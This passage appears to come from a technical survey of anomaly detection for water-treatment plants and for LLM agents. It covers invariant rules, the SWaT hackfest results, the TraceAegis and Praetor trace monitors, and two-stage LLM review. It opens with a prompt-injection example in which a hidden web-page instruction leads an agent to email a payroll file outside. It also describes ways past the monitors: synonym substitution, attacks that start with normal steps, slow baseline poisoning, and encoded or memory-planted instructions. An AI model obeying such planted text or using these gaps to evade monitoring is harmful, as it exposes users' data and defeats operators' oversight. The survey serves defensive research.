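In a hijacked session, the agent reads the planted instruction before it does anything unusual. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's web page that contains hidden instructions to email the payroll to an outside address.

| Step | Action | Likely residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the web page | Uncertain, because pages vary |
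| 2 | Read payroll.csv | Low if the agent often uses this file |
| 3 | Email the file to the outside address | High if the encoding captures the address |

The residuals in this example are inferred, because none of the agent localisation methods described above uses residuals from normal-only training. At best, the largest residual would probably be at step 3. Stopping the email would prevent the theft, but the operator still wouldn't know which page to block. A metadata encoding would record little about the page except its length. A content encoding might reflect the hidden instructions, but an ordinary page on an unfamiliar subject could score just as high.

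A predictor could even miss step 3. Once the instructions are part of its input, it may predict an email to that address, just as a plant predictor can learn to predict a false reading that is already in its input. This is more likely if the normal traces include agents following legitimate instructions in documents.

The Who&When definition of a decisive error wouldn't identify the page either, because the error has to be an agent's mistake and reading the page was part of the task. The first mistake was opening the payroll file at step 2.

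Finding the source of an error requires tracing information backwards. Deng and colleagues give an example in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another misreads it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. A total of five films instead of six doesn't look unusual, so a residual would probably not help. Their method follows the total back to the table and finds that the second agent left out a film. When Liao and colleagues removed tracing from their own method, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 13.5% on the logs from automatically designed teams, and from 32.8% to 1.7% on the others.

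Residuals and tracing could work together. Luo and colleagues link steps partly by searching for numbers, identifiers and specific phrases that recur, leaving out any that were already in the task. In the payroll example, a large residual would flag the email, and a search for its address would lead back to the web page. This combination is also an inference, and the failure logs used to test these tracing methods record agents' mistakes, not hijacked sessions. The search would fail if the page gave the address in a form the agent had to decode. If the attacker had planted the instructions in the agent's memory during an earlier session, the search would lead only to the step that read the memory. The operator would need the older traces to find out how the instructions got there.

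## Fixed rules and language-model reviewers alongside a learned detector

Operators can add fixed rules and a language-model reviewer to a detector trained on normal operation. The rules can cover events that never occurred in the training log, but somebody has to write or approve them. The language model can review flagged sessions and dismiss false alarms, but it can't find attacks in sessions that aren't sent to it.

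### Rules from the design of a plant

An invariant is a condition that must hold whenever a plant is in a given state. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* describes Water Defense, a SWaT detector that engineers built from such conditions. One covers the inlet valve MV-101 and the flow meter next to it:

MV-101 open ⇒ FIT-101 > δ

where δ is the smallest reading that counts as flow. Another covers the level of the first tank and applies in every state of the plant:

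expected level(*k*+1) = expected level(*k*) + α × (inflow(*k*) − outflow(*k*))

Here α converts a flow into a change in level, using the tank's dimensions. The detector raises an alarm if the average gap between the expected level and the LIT-101 reading exceeds a limit that the engineers set by experiment.

In one SWaT attack, the attackers held the LIT-101 reading at 700 mm with the outlet pump off, to make the tank overflow. Suppose the valve is open and the inflow raises the level by 0.5 mm a second (the figures are invented). After a minute the expected level is 730 mm, but the reading is still 700 mm. If the limit on the average gap is 5 mm and the averaging starts with the attack, the alarm sounds after 20 seconds. The attackers could hide the inflow by faking a zero on FIT-101, but zero flow through an open valve would break the first rule, so they would have to fake the valve's state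 too.

Fixed rules need no training data, so they still work for a pump that never ran during the normal recording. A broken rule also narrows the search for the cause. If MV-101 is closed when the tank is at its low mark, either the valve or the level sensor is probably at fault. Several broken rules at once are harder to interpret.

### The 2017 hackfest

In 2017 five teams, four from universities and one from industry, attacked the running plant in a competition. Each had two four-hour sessions to prepare and two hours to attack. The engineers ran the same invariants both inside the controllers and on a separate computer that read its data from the historian.

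| Target | Attacks | Caught in the controllers | Caught at the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pressure and tank levels | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Pumps and chemical dosing | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Controller communications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Operators' displays | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Historian data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wiring between sensors and controllers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 24 |

The three attacks on the historian changed only its stored data, so the controllers still had the true values. Both versions missed the wiring attacks, which lasted a few seconds. During that time the controllers kept using the last readings they had received, and those readings broke no rule.

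In earlier tests, the controller version caught 33 of the engineers' own 37 attacks (89%). Against outside teams in 2016 and 2017, it caught 31 of 49 (63%). Some of the outsiders' attacks never disturbed the water, such as one that blanked an operator's screen. But two of the misses in 2016 exposed gaps in the rules, much like the gaps a training log can have. Nobody had written an invariant for the filter-washing stage or for the water's chemistry.

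Neither version raised a false alarm during normal operation, but *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* gives no figure for how long the engineers watched. They consider false alarms unlikely only if the rules are complete, correct and well tuned. They also ignored alarms raised during unsuccessful attack attempts, and some of those alarms may have been false.

The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The valve MV-101 sometimes took much longer to open than its controller expected, which could set off an alarm. The engineers don't count this as a false alarm, because the detector can't distinguish a failing valve from an attack. Raman and colleagues did count alarms as false when the same valve's slowing caused them, though an operator would have had to investigate them under either definition.

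### What the rules cost

The engineers derived and coded every invariant by hand. They consider this feasible for the 42 sensors and actuators they count at SWaT, but commercial plants may have hundreds or more, and the engineers call for a way to automate the work. A large set of rules can also overload a controller, which is why they built the historian version. They also had to add several invariants to the first set after the 2016 event.

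Writing the rules also requires access to the plant's design, which the operators who worked with Zhou and colleagues often kept confidential. A program can extract rules from the log instead, as the Invariant detector does, but those rules will have the same gaps as the log. A reasonable compromise would be to write rules by hand for the equipment whose failure would do the most damage and use a learned detector for the rest.

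### Rules for agents

An agent's written instructions are the closest thing it has to a plant's design. *Willful Disobedience* describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from those instructions and checks traces against them, and reports a test on 424 customer-service traces. *Tether* (2026) instead checks coding agents against explicit security policies that take account of earlier actions. It had 100% recall and a false-positive rate of 2.3–5.0%, but only on sessions whose actions the software could model.

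Other researchers learn the rules from traces. This can be practical because an agent's repertoire can be small. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found between 6 and 42 distinct kinds of action in the collections it studied, few enough to summarise as a diagram of states and permitted moves. But it also cites a classic result that examples of permitted sequences alone can't, in general, identify the exact set they came from. Rules that allow everything, for instance, fit every normal trace. The designer therefore has to decide how far to generalise from the traces, which affects both missed attacks and false alarms.

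#### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn rules about the order of tools and the circumstances in which an agent uses them. One of their test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks which departments are suitable, and gets a checklist from each one. The software processes normal traces in three steps:

1. It gives each tool a level based on its position in the traces. Departments can come in any order, so they share a level.
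2. It splits each trace into units that follow the levels. A trace with two departments becomes two units, each ending in one department.
3. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

A new trace sets off an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the circumstances match. Sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry would fail this check, even though the tools are used in a normal order.

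The researchers tested the method on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchasing requests. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that judged the traces without the learned rules. The false alarms are calculated from the published precision and accuracy, which imply 300 normal and 300 abnormal test traces for each agent.

| Agent | Method | Abnormal traces caught | False alarms |
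|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 233 | 15 |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 280 | 21 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 227 | 12 |

The learned rules caught about 50 more abnormal traces for each agent, though they raised more false alarms for the purchasing agent. Their false-positive rates were about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. If one session in 50 were abnormal, 37% of the clinic alarms and 21% of the purchasing alarms would be true. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, the clinic false-positive rate was 36% instead of about 3%.

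These tests favour the method, because Liu and colleagues define an abnormal trace as one that breaks the usual order or doesn't fit the circumstances, and they built their examples to match that definition. They also ran TraceAegis at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 tampered sequences in an agent with a fixed five-stage workflow, but they report no false-positive rate for that trial. Zavrak objects that the method needs labelled templates for each scenario. TraceAegis extracts its rules automatically, but an operator would still need known-normal traces for every agent.

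#### Praetor

Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, uses a finite automaton, which is a set of states with a list of permitted moves from each. In Dang's system, Praetor, a state consists of the agent's latest tool and up to three tools before it. Praetor permits a move only if it occurred in the normal traces, and discards states with fewer than three recorded moves onward. It also limits the arguments of each call:

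- A number must fall within the range in the normal traces, slightly widened.
- The embedding of a text must be close enough to the average of earlier ones.
- A sensitive value, such as a file path, must exactly match an earlier one.

Praetor blocks any call that breaks these limits, so every blocked call can also serve as an alarm. After training on 400 normal customer-service traces, it blocked 12 calls in 100 other normal traces. Only two of the 100 tasks failed as a result, which is the 2% failure rate that Dang reports, but someone reviewing the alarms would have had 12 to investigate. Rare sequences of tools caused most of them. With a collection of 5,000 traces, the failure rate fell to 0.2%.

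In three structured jobs, including customer service and database administration, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 79.0% without any defence. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel-planning agent and 12.6% of the time against a research agent. The work of these two agents varies more, so the automaton has to permit more moves.

The number of earlier tools included in each state also matters. Dang tested attacks that began with three normal steps. All of them succeeded when a state included one earlier tool, 45% succeeded when it included two, and none succeeded when it included three. Including a fourth raised the share of normal tasks that failed to 3.2%, and a fifth raised it to 7.1%, because the traces were spread thinly over many states and the software discarded more legitimate states.

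The automaton accepts some attacks. For example, an agent could read 100 customer tickets in a row if each move from one ticket to the next was normal. Replacing words with synonyms got 18% of altered malicious texts past the embedding check. Exact matching cut this to 0.4%, provided the operator's list of sensitive arguments was complete.

Tool changes caused the same trouble as they do for learned detectors. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. The rate fell to 3.8% after people approved 350 new sequences, which took an estimated 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds each. That is not long to decide whether a sequence is safe to treat as normal from then on.

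### Two-stage review

In TraceAegis, the language model examines traces that have passed the first check, so it can only add alarms. In two-stage review, a lightweight detector scores every session and a language model reads only the sessions the detector flags, which lets the language model dismiss false alarms. This takes much less compute than having the language model read every session.

Google Cloud's documentation for Agent Anomaly Detection describes this arrangement. The analysis of flagged sessions includes a written explanation of the verdict, and a third layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments.

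The service works from logs, which must include the agent's prompts and responses. It does not delay the agent, so an alarm may come after the harm. According to the documentation, the service detects tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread between agents, agents that abandon their role, and excessive use of resources. *260 things we announced at Google Cloud Next '26* (Kennedy and Ulander, 2026) describes the reviewer as an "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model that evaluates another system's output. A separate product looks for signs of known attacks, such as connections to malicious addresses.

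According to Google Cloud's reference for programmers, each finding has a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten findings with a score of 0.9 should be real anomalies, but the reference includes no data to check this. None of the three documents includes recall, a false-positive rate or any test results.

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends sending unusual behaviour to a person for review and escalating security-related anomalies immediately. It warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads staff to ignore real problems. It also recommends updating the baseline continually, and weekly for agents still under active development. A slow attacker exploited continual updating in Helm and colleagues' simulation.

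#### An example with 10,000 sessions

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 sessions are hijacked. The first stage has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 160 hijacked sessions and 490 normal ones. A language model then reviews these 650 sessions. It confirms 90% of the hijacked ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the normal ones, which leaves 144 true alarms and 49 false ones.

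| Arrangement | Sessions the language model reads | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Both stages | 650 | 144 | 49 | 75% |
| Both stages, lower first threshold | 2,150 | 171 | 196 | 47% |
| Language model alone | 10,000 | 180 | 980 | 16% |

The second stage removes 90% of the false alarms, but it can't recover the 40 hijacked sessions that the first stage missed, and it wrongly dismisses another 16. Overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and a perfect reviewer would raise it only to 80%.

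Lowering the first threshold recovers some of the missed sessions. The third row shows the result if this raises the first stage's recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 20%. The language model then has over three times as many sessions to read, and four times as many false alarms remain.

If only ten of the 10,000 sessions were hijacked, the original arrangement would produce about seven true alarms and 50 false ones. The reviewer's false-positive rate could also be much higher than 10%. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor whose rate ranged from about 4% to 31%. Sessions that reach the second stage are unusual by definition, so a rate measured on ordinary sessions is probably too low for them.

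#### Sessions that look normal step by step

The first stage may miss the sessions that a language model would be best at judging. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied attacks that used only legitimate tools, so each step looked reasonable even though the session had moved away from the user's task. They tried nine measures of individual steps with three language models, and the best combination had an AUROC of 0.735. A first stage based on such measures would pass many of these sessions without review.

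The researchers then had language models score each session on whether the agent had kept to its role, pursued the user's goal and relied on proper evidence. This raised the AUROC on the same sessions to between 0.975 and 0.989. Their live monitor, RGE, uses a language model to describe each step in a fixed format and ordinary code to add up the deviations and decide whether to intervene. An auditor can therefore trace each decision, but RGE needs about one language-model call per step, which is a lot for a first stage.

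A fixed rule takes little enough compute to run on every session. In the example, a rule that checks email recipients against an approved list might catch ten of the 40 hijacked sessions that the first stage missed. Sending those alarms straight to a person would raise overall recall from 72% to 77%, but the rule would also raise a false alarm whenever a user had a good reason to write to someone not on the list.
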